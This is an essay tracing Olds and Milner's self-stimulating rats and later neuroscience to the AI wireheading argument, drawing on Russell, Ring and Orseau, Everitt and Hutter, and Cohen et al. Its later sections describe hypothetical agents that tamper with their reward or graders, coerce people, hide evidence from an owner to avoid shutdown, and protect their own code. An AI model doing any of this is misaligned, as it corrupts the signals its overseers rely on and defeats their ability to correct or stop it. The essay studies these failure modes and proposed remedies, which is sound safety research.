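# The wireheading parable: Olds and Milner's rats and AI that seizes its reward

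## What did Olds and Milner's rats do?

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University in Montreal reported that rats would press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have turned the rats into a parable about a machine that learns by trying to raise a score, and that might one day take control of the score itself and stop doing the work it was meant to measure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells it this way in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book about keeping control of AI.

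The parable is about reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which numerical scores adjust a program's behaviour so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received +1 for winning a game. The reward signal is the number the learner receives, as distinct from the result the designers wanted, which in AlphaGo's case was good play. Training produces a policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Wireheading means getting reward by acting on the mechanism that produces it instead of doing what the mechanism was meant to reward. The word comes from the wire in the rat's head. The rat's own behaviour is usually called self-stimulation, in which an animal or a person works a switch that sends current into their own brain.

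The popular version of the rats' story is about half right, and people added the wrong half later.

### The electrode that missed

Olds came to McGill with a doctorate in psychology and little laboratory skill. According to Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, the psychologist Donald Hebb let Olds work as he chose, and Olds got a key to a basement storeroom of wood and old equipment. Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, taught him how to implant electrodes.

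Olds was aiming for the reticular system, a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. A group at Yale had just found an area where electrical stimulation made animals avoid whatever had triggered it, and Olds wondered whether animals would seek out stimulation in other areas. In one rat, as Olds recalled in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1956), the electrode missed the midbrain and ended up in a nerve pathway from the rhinencephalon, a group of structures further forward.

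Olds put this rat in a large box and gave it a mild shock to the brain each time it went to corner A. It kept going back. Eventually it wandered off and fell asleep, but the next day it seemed even keener on the corner. Olds at first attributed this to curiosity. Then he started giving the rat a pulse for every step towards corner B, and it got there within five minutes. After that he could steer it to almost any spot in the box.

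Next he kept food from the rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped runway with mash in both arms. The rat would get current halfway down the right arm. It learned to run to that point and stop, and it never went on to the mash. This was one rat after one day's fast, but it is the earliest result anything like the later stories of starvation.

To measure how much a rat wanted the current, Olds and Milner had the animal deliver it to itself by pressing a lever, in a box of the type B. F. Skinner had developed, and counted the presses. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn the lever and then pressed it about once every five seconds, or about 700 times an hour. After half an hour the experimenter cut the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One free pulse started it pressing again, and Olds could repeat the cycle as often as he liked.

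The rat pressed the lever only seven times after it stopped delivering stimulation, far fewer than we would expect from an animal that couldn't stop itself.

Olds and Milner published their method in December 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. They placed an electrode at a known site in each rat's brain, gave the rat a lever that delivered current, and compared periods with the current on and off. The septal area, near the midline towards the front of the brain, looked like the most rewarding site in this first batch. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the current had to be rewarding in itself, because the lever brought the rats nothing else and they pressed it about as readily as animals work for natural rewards.

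### It depended on where the wire went

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a review in *Science*, describes an early survey with 76 electrodes placed at more or less random points in the midbrain and forebrain. The rats sought more stimulation at 36 of those points and avoided it at 11. At the remaining 29, it had neither effect.

Rats stepped on a pedal that delivered no current about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. These presses were accidental, because the pedal sat where the rats stood to look out of the box's only opening. When the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and some pressed far more often.

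| Where the electrode sat | Presses per hour, from Olds |
|---|---|
| Midbrain tegmentum, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | often around 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 at the high end |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 at the low end |

The famous feat of endurance also involved the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and thirst. Olds left a rat with an electrode in the front part of its hypothalamus alone with the pedal for two days. It pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Olds calls this pattern typical of hypothalamic sites, where rats kept pressing until they were physically exhausted.

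Rats with electrodes in the septal area behaved differently. One of them pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for only one hour each day. When Olds left the pedal in for 24 hours, the same rat pressed about 1,000 times in the whole day. It seems to have had enough. So rats could get their fill of stimulation at the site that had looked best in 1954, and the marathon pressing was done by a later rat with its electrode elsewhere.

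Retellings tend to combine what different rats did. In the 1958 review, the rates of 5,000 presses an hour come from one-hour daily sessions, and the rate in the 26-hour run was less than half that. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, describes some of Olds's rats as pressing for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, which can easily be read as one rat doing both.

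The drive was still strong. In one test, rats could give themselves three pulses of brain current at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. The experimenters raised the shock to the feet until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats running for brain current put up with far stronger shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without any. Olds thought the drive was in some cases at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

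He also ran hungry rats through a maze, some for current and some for food, and the two groups learned at nearly the same speed. The best evidence comes from the first run of each day, before the rats had felt any current. Those runs averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the following days. The rats got no free pulse beforehand, so they were running for current they remembered from earlier days. Presumably, then, the first lever-box rat had learned that the lever no longer worked, and still wanted the current.

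That taste was also linked to ordinary appetites. At some sites, a hungry rat pressed more than a full one. At others, pressing depended on the level of male hormones. One castrated rat pressed for a weak current while testosterone injections were working, but ignored a much stronger one after they wore off. Olds concluded that the reward system is divided into parts that serve hunger, sex and so on. On this reading, the electrode was activating the same system that food and sex normally do.

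### The rats that starved

Olds's review in *Science* reports no rat starving to death. *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) credits the earliest account of rats neglecting their bodily needs to Olds's paper on satiation, published the same year as the review, in which rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed to exhaustion. But the claim that rats will starve themselves for current rests mainly on two independent experiments published at almost the same time in 1965.

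Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, offered rats food for one hour a day, during which they could also press for current. Some starved themselves. Rossi and Stutz note that the electrode sites where this happened lay mostly along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. In a second experiment, Spies gave hungry rats a choice between food and current. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, the outer part of the hypothalamus, kept choosing current as their fast grew longer, while those with electrodes elsewhere showed no such preference.

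Routtenberg and Lindy's rats could feed for only one hour a day, and every minute they spent at the current lever came out of that hour. A rat with food in its cage all day can spend hours at the lever and still eat. Starving was still a terrible choice for the rats on the one-hour schedule, but the finding is narrower than the claim that rats with a lever forget to eat.

Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current simply killed the rats' appetite. They gave 16 rats a choice between current and water, and later between current and food, in half-hour daily sessions that were the animals' only chance to drink or eat. Eight rats almost totally neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The experimenters had taped the exact pattern of current that each rat gave itself. They then switched off the current lever and played the tape back into the rat's brain while it pressed for food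 or water. The rats got the same stimulation without having to press for it, and they ate and drank about as much as usual.

The rats chose the current over food only when they had to work for the food, so the current had not made them less hungry. Of the eight rats that neglected both, seven had electrodes squarely in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in the midbrain area where its fibres converge. These eight had also pressed faster for current from the start. Rossi and Stutz admit that they couldn't tell whether the electrode's location mattered in itself or only because it gave a stronger reward.

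Even with electrodes in that tract, a hungry rat may still choose food over stimulation. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making than Food* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017), five underfed rats with electrodes there chose between a half-second burst of current and one or two sugar pellets. They either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference, depending on the frequency of the current and the number of pellets. The study was small, and its set-up was gentler than the older ones. The experimenters used the lowest current that would keep a rat pressing briskly and imposed a five-second wait after each choice, which prevented rapid pressing.

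Russell writes that the rat pressed the lever again and again, "never stopping to eat or drink, until it collapsed", and cites Olds's review in *Science*. "Again and again" is accurate for the hypothalamic rats. "Collapsed" is lurid but defensible for an animal that fell asleep after 26 hours of pressing, though Russell leaves out that it woke up and carried on. The claim about food and drink is the problem, because the review describes the foot-shock test and the mazes but no rat that wastes away with food available. That happened in the deprivation experiments, to some rats, with electrodes at some sites, on a tight feeding schedule.

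It is more accurate to say that some rats with an electrode in the right part of the hypothalamus, and access to food for only an hour a day, choose the current over food and starve. That is still alarming enough for a parable, since something has plainly gone wrong in an animal that starves itself for electrical stimulation, even if not every rat does so.

### People, and wanting without pleasure

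Russell adds that humans "fare no better" and mentions people who stimulated themselves thousands of times and neglected food and hygiene. The human evidence comes from a handful of patients, all of whom were already ill when they received a switch to stimulate themselves.

Portenoy and colleagues described the most striking case in 1986. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, but it also gave her erotic sensations. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged her family to keep it away from her, then soon demanded it back.

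Somebody who begs to have the switch taken away is not simply enjoying herself, which raises the question of whether the rats felt pleasure. The early vocabulary tended to obscure that question. The title of the 1954 paper uses the term "positive reinforcement", which describes behaviour, in that the rats did more of whatever brought the current. But by 1956 Olds was writing in *Scientific American* about "pleasure centers", and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, still credits the two men with having "brought pleasure into the brain". Lever pressing shows only that a rat will work for the current, not that the current feels good, and a rat cannot tell us what it feels.

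Rats' facial expressions give some evidence of whether they feel pleasure. They lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has used these expressions for decades to separate what he calls "wanting" (the pull towards a reward) from "liking" (the pleasure of having it). In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats at points where current made them eat. If the current worked by making food taste nicer, the rats should have licked their lips more. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. Olds had found that points in the same region that increased eating usually also gave extremely high rates of self-stimulation.

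Berridge and Terry Robinson later took the opposite approach and destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger that brain reward circuits rely on, in another group of rats. Those rats no longer sought out food, but they still made the normal happy face when sugar reached their tongues. Facial expressions are indirect evidence and don't rule out that some electrodes also produced pleasure, but they do show that an animal can pursue something hard without liking it any better.

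In 1963, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, reported on two patients who, unlike the rats, could describe what they felt. One, a man with narcolepsy, favoured a button wired to his septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he sometimes pressed it frantically to try to reach one, but never did. The other, a man with epilepsy, had more buttons to choose from. He pressed one that irritated him more often than the one he found most pleasant. He told Heath that it made him feel he was about to remember something, and that he kept pressing to get hold of the memory.

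## Why would a reinforcement learner take over its own reward?

### From science fiction to AI theory

Fiction writers wrote about the rats well before AI researchers did. In January 1969 the magazine *Galaxy* ran Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, under the title *The Organleggers*. In it, a man is found dead in a locked Los Angeles apartment, apparently having starved himself, with a device plugged into his head that delivers current. Niven is usually credited with the word "wirehead". His stories explain it with an exaggerated version of the experiment, in which rats press for current until they die, so the exaggeration was part of the word's meaning almost from the start.

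*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, cites Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) as its earliest source on the wireheading problem, but Omohundro argued nearly the opposite of the parable. He expected almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions (the measures by which they rank outcomes) from modification, and to protect the systems that measure utility from corruption. Somebody saving for a house gains nothing by editing the balance on her banking app, and on this view a rational machine likewise gains nothing by faking its own score.

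Ring and Orseau got a different answer for reinforcement learners in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They started from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it's useful for asking where reward maximisation would lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel, as Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) notes.

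Ring and Orseau gave such an agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's inputs and runs whatever program the agent sends it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. A reinforcement learner can program it to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step.

Ring and Orseau considered an agent that isn't sure the box exists, under assumptions that discourage using it. If there is no box, honest behaviour yields the full reward of 1 and trying to use the box yields nothing. The agent still uses the box once the probability that it exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the reward the agent expects from honest behaviour if the box does exist. This threshold is two-thirds when r̄ is 0.5 and about 83% when r̄ is 0.8.

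Two of their other agents also used the box: one whose goal was a certain pattern of observations, and one that tried to predict its next input. Only an agent designed to learn as much as possible about its environment had reason to leave the box mostly alone, since it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. So the problem arises for agents whose goal is a state of their own inputs, even if that input isn't reward. The woman with the banking app doesn't have this problem because her goal is a house.

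Dario Amodei and colleagues raised the same worry about practical machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described agents that could give themselves high reward "by fiat". For example, an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts its score. They found this especially concerning when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

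### AlphaGo leaves the board

Russell's version of the argument, in chapter 8 of *Human Compatible*, starts with AlphaGo, a system that cannot wirehead. AlphaGo's world consists of 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone. It can only place a stone on an empty point. Its model of the world doesn't include the computer it runs on or the small section of code that works out whether it has won, so it can't act on either, and its reward arrives "from outside the universe".

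This works because engineers have walled AlphaGo off from its surroundings and because AlphaGo isn't very intelligent. Russell then imagines AlphaGo++, whose design is closer to what we might expect of human-level AI. In training it plays a near-copy of itself, so it wins only about half its games however good it gets. It can't explain from the Go board alone where its opponent's moves come from, or what physics carries out its own decisions, so it looks for a larger world that would explain them. By experiment it works out the laws of the computer and its own code, and infers that somebody else must exist to account for them. It tries out patterns of stones to see whether anyone can read them. Eventually it develops a language and persuades the people outside to reprogram its reward so that it always gets +1.

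Russell calls this conclusion "inevitable" for a sufficiently capable AlphaGo++ designed to maximise its reward signal. That seems too strong for the story as he tells it, because stones on a board are a very narrow channel for communication and the people at the other end could refuse. The story does show the incentive. If a reward maximiser can find a way out that yields more reward than playing Go, it will use it. Whether training produces a reward maximiser is a separate question, and Russell warns a few pages later that talk of a robot's "purpose" is fine for intuition but cannot lead to theorems about real machines.

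The story is less far-fetched when people supply the reward, because the system already deals with them and doesn't need to discover the outside world through Go. Russell expects such a system to work out how to control the humans and force them to give it maximal reward all the time. He agrees that this would be pointless self-delusion, but he thinks it follows from how reinforcement learning is defined, whenever the machine can modify the process that generates its reward.

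### The work and the score

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem into symbols. The agent's action leads to a state of the world, s, whose true utility is u(s). The agent never sees u(s). It sees only an observed reward r, which has passed through a delusion function d_s on the way:

r = d_s(u(s))

The delusion function d_s has a subscript because it is part of the state s, so an action that changes the world can also change how the world gets reported to the agent. Normally d_s returns u(s) unchanged, so the reward r equals u(s). If the agent has rigged its sensor to read 1, d_s returns 1 whatever u(s) is.

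Suppose a robot's job is to clean a kitchen, and a program uses camera images to grade the result from 0 to 1. The robot can either clean or rewrite the grading program.

| The robot's action | True utility u(s) | Observed reward r |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewrite the grading program | 0.1 | 1 |

A robot that maximises r rewrites the program, because rewriting yields 1 and cleaning yields 0.8. One that maximises expected u cleans, because by that measure cleaning still yields 0.8 but rewriting yields only 0.1. Both robots may know exactly what rewriting the program would do.

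Suppose that the rewrite sometimes fails, leaving a dirty kitchen and an accurate score of 0.1. If it succeeds with probability p, tampering gives the reward maximiser an expected reward of p + 0.1(1 − p), which beats 0.8 once p passes about 0.78. If the robot were a better cleaner and could score 0.95 without tampering, p would have to pass about 0.94. High rewards for cleaning and a well-guarded grader can therefore prevent tampering for a while, but p is likely to rise as the robot becomes more capable. The utility maximiser doesn't tamper at any value of p.

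Everitt and Hutter compare reward maximisers and utility maximisers to people facing the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a life of pleasant delusions but would make them useless to the real world. Only the reward maximiser would plug itself in.

Building a utility maximiser instead requires somebody to write down its utility function, u, which is easy enough for winning positions in chess but hard for a goal like making people happy. The function also has to work on the agent's internal model of the world, which designers may not be able to interpret if it is a neural network. Bill Hibbard, who proposed agents of this kind, accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that they need an accurate model of the world. This doesn't trouble him much, because an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example,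 a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

### Ways to tamper

The delusion function shows that the score no longer tracks the work, but not how this came about. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways this can happen. The kitchen robot could change the grading program or its output, which is reward function tampering. If the program learns from the owner's ratings, the robot could interfere with those ratings. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and count it as a form of function tampering, because corrupted feedback ends up changing the function. Or the robot could leave the program alone and tamper with its inputs, for example by taping a photograph of a spotless kitchen over the camera lens.

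If the robot merely hides the dirty pans in the oven, that is specification gaming. The program, the ratings and the camera all work as designed, but the robot has found a way to meet the standard without washing the pans.

One of Everitt and colleagues' examples of function tampering resembles AlphaGo++'s escape on a small scale. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of in-game moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. They also include Olds and Milner's rats as a real case, but they give the exaggerated version, in which the animals were "even forgetting to eat and sleep".

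Tampering and specification gaming can be hard to distinguish. In one experiment, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) lists this as an ordinary loophole and reserves "wireheading" for interference with how rewards are computed or observed. But the gripper got its reward by blocking the camera's view, so it could just as well count as input tampering. The classification matters because a better standard for giving reward can fix specification gaming, whereas preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

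### Treating the score as evidence

Russell thinks the trouble comes from confusing reward signals with actual rewards, which standard reinforcement learning treats as the same thing. He proposes that the learner maximise the actual reward, which it never observes directly, and treat the signal as a report on how much it has accumulated. He compares the actual reward to "brownie points in heaven" and the signal to a tally of them. Seizing control of the tally doesn't add any points, and it stops the learner from finding out how many it is getting. A rational learner of this kind would therefore leave the signal alone.

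Everitt and Hutter defined a learner that uses rewards as evidence about the true utility function, and Russell cites their paper in an endnote as a possible solution to wireheading. In its simplest form, however, the learner wireheads just like an ordinary reward maximiser.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen example considers the state in which it has rewritten the grading program. It is 90% confident that this state is worth 0.1, because the kitchen is dirty, and 10% confident that it is worth 1, perhaps because the owner only cares about seeing a high score. It also knows that the score will read 1 after the rewrite. If it treats every score as the true worth of the state, that 1 will rule out a worth of 0.1, and the robot will conclude that the state is worth 1. Because the robot can foresee this, it values rewriting at 1 and cleaning at 0.8, so it rewrites the program.

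Everitt and Hutter prove that once the learner has updated on a reward r, the expected utility of the state is always r, so the learner ranks its actions as a reward maximiser would.

The learner has to be able to doubt the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter's rule compares the reward the learner expects to observe in a state with the reward it would expect from its beliefs about utility alone. After a rewrite, the robot is certain to observe a 1, but its beliefs about what the owner wants give a 1 only a 10% chance. These predictions differ, so the rule forbids the rewrite. For the remaining actions, the observed reward drops out of the calculation, and the learner evaluates them by its current beliefs about utility. By those beliefs, rewriting would be worth only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

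With this rule, the designers don't have to list every action that counts as tampering, and the learner can still learn from rewards that haven't been tampered with. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look inside the fridge shouldn't make you believe there's milk in it, but seeing the milk should.

Whether the rule prevents tampering depends largely on the prior, the learner's beliefs before it sees any evidence. If the robot were certain from the start that its owner wanted a reading of 1, the two predictions would match, the rule would allow the rewrite, and the robot would tamper. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify a suitable prior robustly.

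Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant run into the same difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An ordinary reinforcement learner keeps working against each attempt to stop it wireheading, but they write that "the problem vanishes" for agents that evaluate possible futures with their current estimate of utility instead of predicting what reward they will receive. However, a human still has to specify the prior from which the agent learns what is valuable. If the agent is only decent on average at recognising valuable things, wireheading could return, since it might mistake a photograph of a clean kitchen for a clean kitchen.

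Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why more evidence wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose we send an agent a large reward to show that we like something about the world, and leave it to work out what. It may conclude that the clean kitchen satisfied us, or that sending the reward did. Every honest reward fits both hypotheses. If the agent tampers and receives a reward of 1, that fits the second hypothesis better. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, so a learner will avoid tampering only if it heavily favours the kitchen hypothesis from the start. Russell's short account of brownie points assumes such a learner without explaining how to build one.

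### What would a wireheader do next?

A machine that has fixed its own reward at the maximum might seem harmless. It already has the reward it was seeking, and the rats that starved beside a working lever suggest it would neglect everything else.

But those rats were bad at maximising current, because if they had stopped to eat, they could have lived to press the lever for much longer. A machine that plans ahead to maximise its total reward would protect whatever that reward depended on, including its power supply and its control of the grader.

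How dangerous a wireheader is depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the kitchen robot has rewritten its grading program and now collects a reward of 1 every day. Each day there is a 1% chance that the owner notices and switches it off, after which it gets nothing, so it can expect about 100 days of reward. If it hides the evidence and cuts the risk to 0.1% a day, it can expect about 1,000. Deceiving its owner therefore raises its expected reward roughly tenfold if it counts all future reward, but by less than 1%, from 0.99 to 0.999, if it counts only tomorrow's.

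Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion about an AIXI-like agent whose code the environment can modify. In their simplified case, the environment either leaves the agent's code intact or replaces it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets zero reward. With the delusion box, the intact agent gets a reward of 1 at every step. Maximising reward is then the same as keeping its code intact, so the best possible reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The argument covers a special case in which the agent already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from agents that have to learn.

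Ring and Orseau also find that the comparison with human drug use only partly fits. Their reinforcement learner replaces its reward but still receives the rest of its information about the world, so it can reason as well as before. An agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations, however, has to blind itself to cheat. They suggest that this agent might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

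Such a machine would also be hard to correct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that an agent with an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop, and that designers can't control the reward once the agent has replaced the reward function. The designers could lower the kitchen robot's score, but the robot would still receive a 1.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's continued survival. Their argument depends on what they call "a few assumptions". Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* discusses two of them. One is that the agent has a wide enough range of actions to intervene in its reward, which is false of AlphaGo but much more plausible for an agent with internet access. The other is that a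 sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game if winning is possible. Here, the less capable players would be the people trying to keep control of the reward. This second assumption is nearly true by definition, since "advanced" implies being good at finding winning strategies, and it doesn't tell us whether anyone will build such an agent.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about all of them. These include making the agent imitate humans, making it averse to risk, and making it myopic, so that it cares only about the near future. A myopic kitchen robot might still rewrite its grading program to raise tomorrow's score, but it would have little reason to stop its owner from changing the program back the day after.

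## How far does a trained agent resemble the rat?

### Getting to the lever

Olds and Milner put in the electrode, built the lever and wired the two together, so the rat only had to press the lever. Without such help, Russell's AlphaGo++ has to infer that something outside its world produces its reward, find a way to reach that source, and pursue the result before ever experiencing it.

The rats also received their first current without pressing a lever. Olds rewarded his first rat for walking towards a corner before any rat had a lever, and laboratories still start in much the same way. In *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) trained rats to press by rewarding closer and closer attempts, and later gave them a free one-second burst of stimulation before every trial. In the procedure in *Sustained pain-related depression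 of behavior*, rats receive five free bursts in the ten seconds before each 50-second period at the lever.

The rats are good evidence that an animal will come back for current it has already felt. They are much weaker evidence about whether an animal that only knew about the electrode would seek one out. The pain patient who tampered with her stimulator comes closest to Russell's machine, but she had already felt the current.

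A machine could also discover how to seize its reward by chance, as the rats did. During training, a learning agent chooses its actions partly at random. If one of those actions happens to raise the score by changing the grader, training will make that action more common, whether or not the agent understood what it had done. The agent must be able to alter the grader, but it doesn't need much intelligence. Russell's machine instead works out in advance how to seize its reward, and the rat experiments provide no example of that.

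### Reward or surprise?

It's also unclear which signal the current replaced. Many reinforcement learning programs learn from a prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), the neuroscientist David Redish explains this with a soda machine. If you pay for one soda and get two, you'll be keener to use the machine again, and if you get none, you'll be less keen. If you get the one you paid for, you learn nothing, although you still enjoy the soda.

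Brains seem to do something similar. Wolfram Schultz's group found that dopamine cells fire in bursts when an animal gets a surprising reward, but not when a cue has already predicted it. In 1996, Read Montague and colleagues recognised this pattern as the prediction error from reinforcement learning. A drug or a current that releases dopamine directly might therefore produce a false error signal without changing the reward itself.

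In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish worked out what would happen if drugs such as cocaine did this. Leaving aside delays and later rewards, an ordinary learner updates the value V that it expects from an action like this:

error = R − V

new V = old V + (learning rate × error)

With a reward R of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, V goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, and levels off at 1. At that point the error is zero and learning stops. Redish's drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that the learner can never predict away:

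error = the larger of (R − V + D) and D

With a surge of 0.5, the first error is 1.5 and V rises to 0.75. The next error is 0.75, which takes V to 1.125. R − V + D is then only 0.375, but the error can't fall below D, so it is 0.5 and V rises to 1.375. Every later dose adds another 0.25 to V.

| Rewards so far | V, ordinary reward | V, with surge and floor | V, with surge but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
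| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.375 | 1.313 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 1.625 | 1.406 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 3.125 | 1.499 |

The floor causes the runaway growth. Without it, V levels off at 1.5, just as it would with a reward of 1.5. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value grows without limit in a brain, because brains compensate for repeated doses. When he made each dose weaken dopamine's effect by 1%, the values stayed finite and the simulated addict behaved much the same.

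A machine that rewrites its score changes its reward, but its prediction error still works properly. The kitchen robot would learn to expect no more than the score of 1 it gets from tampering. In Redish's model, the learned value of a drug keeps rising beyond the reward the drug delivers. If the electrode worked the same way, the rats' frenzy came from a fault in their learning that a machine with a rewritten score wouldn't share.

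Later experiments have given the model mixed support. It predicted that experienced animals would show two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers observed both, though Redish notes that they occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a dopamine target in the forebrain. In another test, Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one and cut the dose on the other. The model implies that even a small dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results didn't fit that prediction.

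The model also predicts that blocking should not occur with drugs. In blocking, a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone added later, because the food comes as no surprise. A drug should always produce a prediction error, so the rat should learn about the tone as well. But the first tests found ordinary blocking with drugs. Then Jaffe and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders*, tested 134 rats with either food or nicotine and found blocking with food but not with nicotine. According to Redish, most rats in this study showed normal blocking with nicotine too, and only those that responded most strongly to the drug did not.

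Other findings are harder to reconcile with value that keeps rising. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir and colleagues, 2007) found that rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, even though cocaine raises dopamine far more. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) objects that earlier computational models make drug users indifferent to punishment from the start, whereas animals become indifferent only after long use. Redish now thinks that addiction has many causes and that most animals given drugs never lose control, so his 2004 model may describe a minority of them.

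All of those experiments used drugs. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested stimulation itself, in rats whose dopamine neurons they had modified to fire in response to light. Six rats got 20 pulses a second, which is close to the natural signal for a prediction error. They pressed a lever for the light when every press delivered it, but didn't keep pressing when it took an average of five and then ten presses, although they still worked for sugar pellets that took as many. Five other rats got 50 pulses a second, faster than these neurons naturally fire, and worked about as hard for the light as for the pellets. A sound they associated with the light made them press the lever for light and not the one for food, so they seem to have wanted that particular reward.

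Rats could still learn from the slower stimulation. When the experimenters delivered it along with food that a light already predicted, rats learned about an extra sound that they would normally have ignored. So rats learned from a fairly faithful copy of the error even though it gave them little reason to work for it, while the stimulation they did work for acted like a reward.

Electrodes like Olds's probably acted on dopamine less directly than this. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues note that dopamine fibres are very thin and hard to excite with electric current, yet rats will work for current in the medial forebrain bundle that is too weak to excite many of them. The usual explanation was that the current excites other fibres, which then drive the dopamine neurons. They argue instead that these fibres and the dopamine neurons carry reward signals partly in parallel. Their laboratory had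 also found that rats can compare this stimulation with sugar water in the mouth, and that they value the two together more than either alone. The stimulation therefore looks more like additional reward than a broken error signal, so the parable's comparison of the electrode to a seized reward holds up reasonably well.

### Pizza and trash

Being trained by a reward is different from seizing it, though. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argued that reward shapes a policy but need not become its goal. His essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely when high reward follows them and don't require the learner to predict the effects of its actions.

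Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. This definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, which then makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in future. You may have been thinking that your friends are fun, or that the pizza shop is nearby. Neither thought is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make you care about reward. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have been strengthened too, and you would have become slightly more of a reward optimizer. Turner accepts that this can lead to wireheading, but he considers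 it only one of many ways that values can form.

People may be closer to reward optimizers than this example suggests. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to prediction error in the brain.

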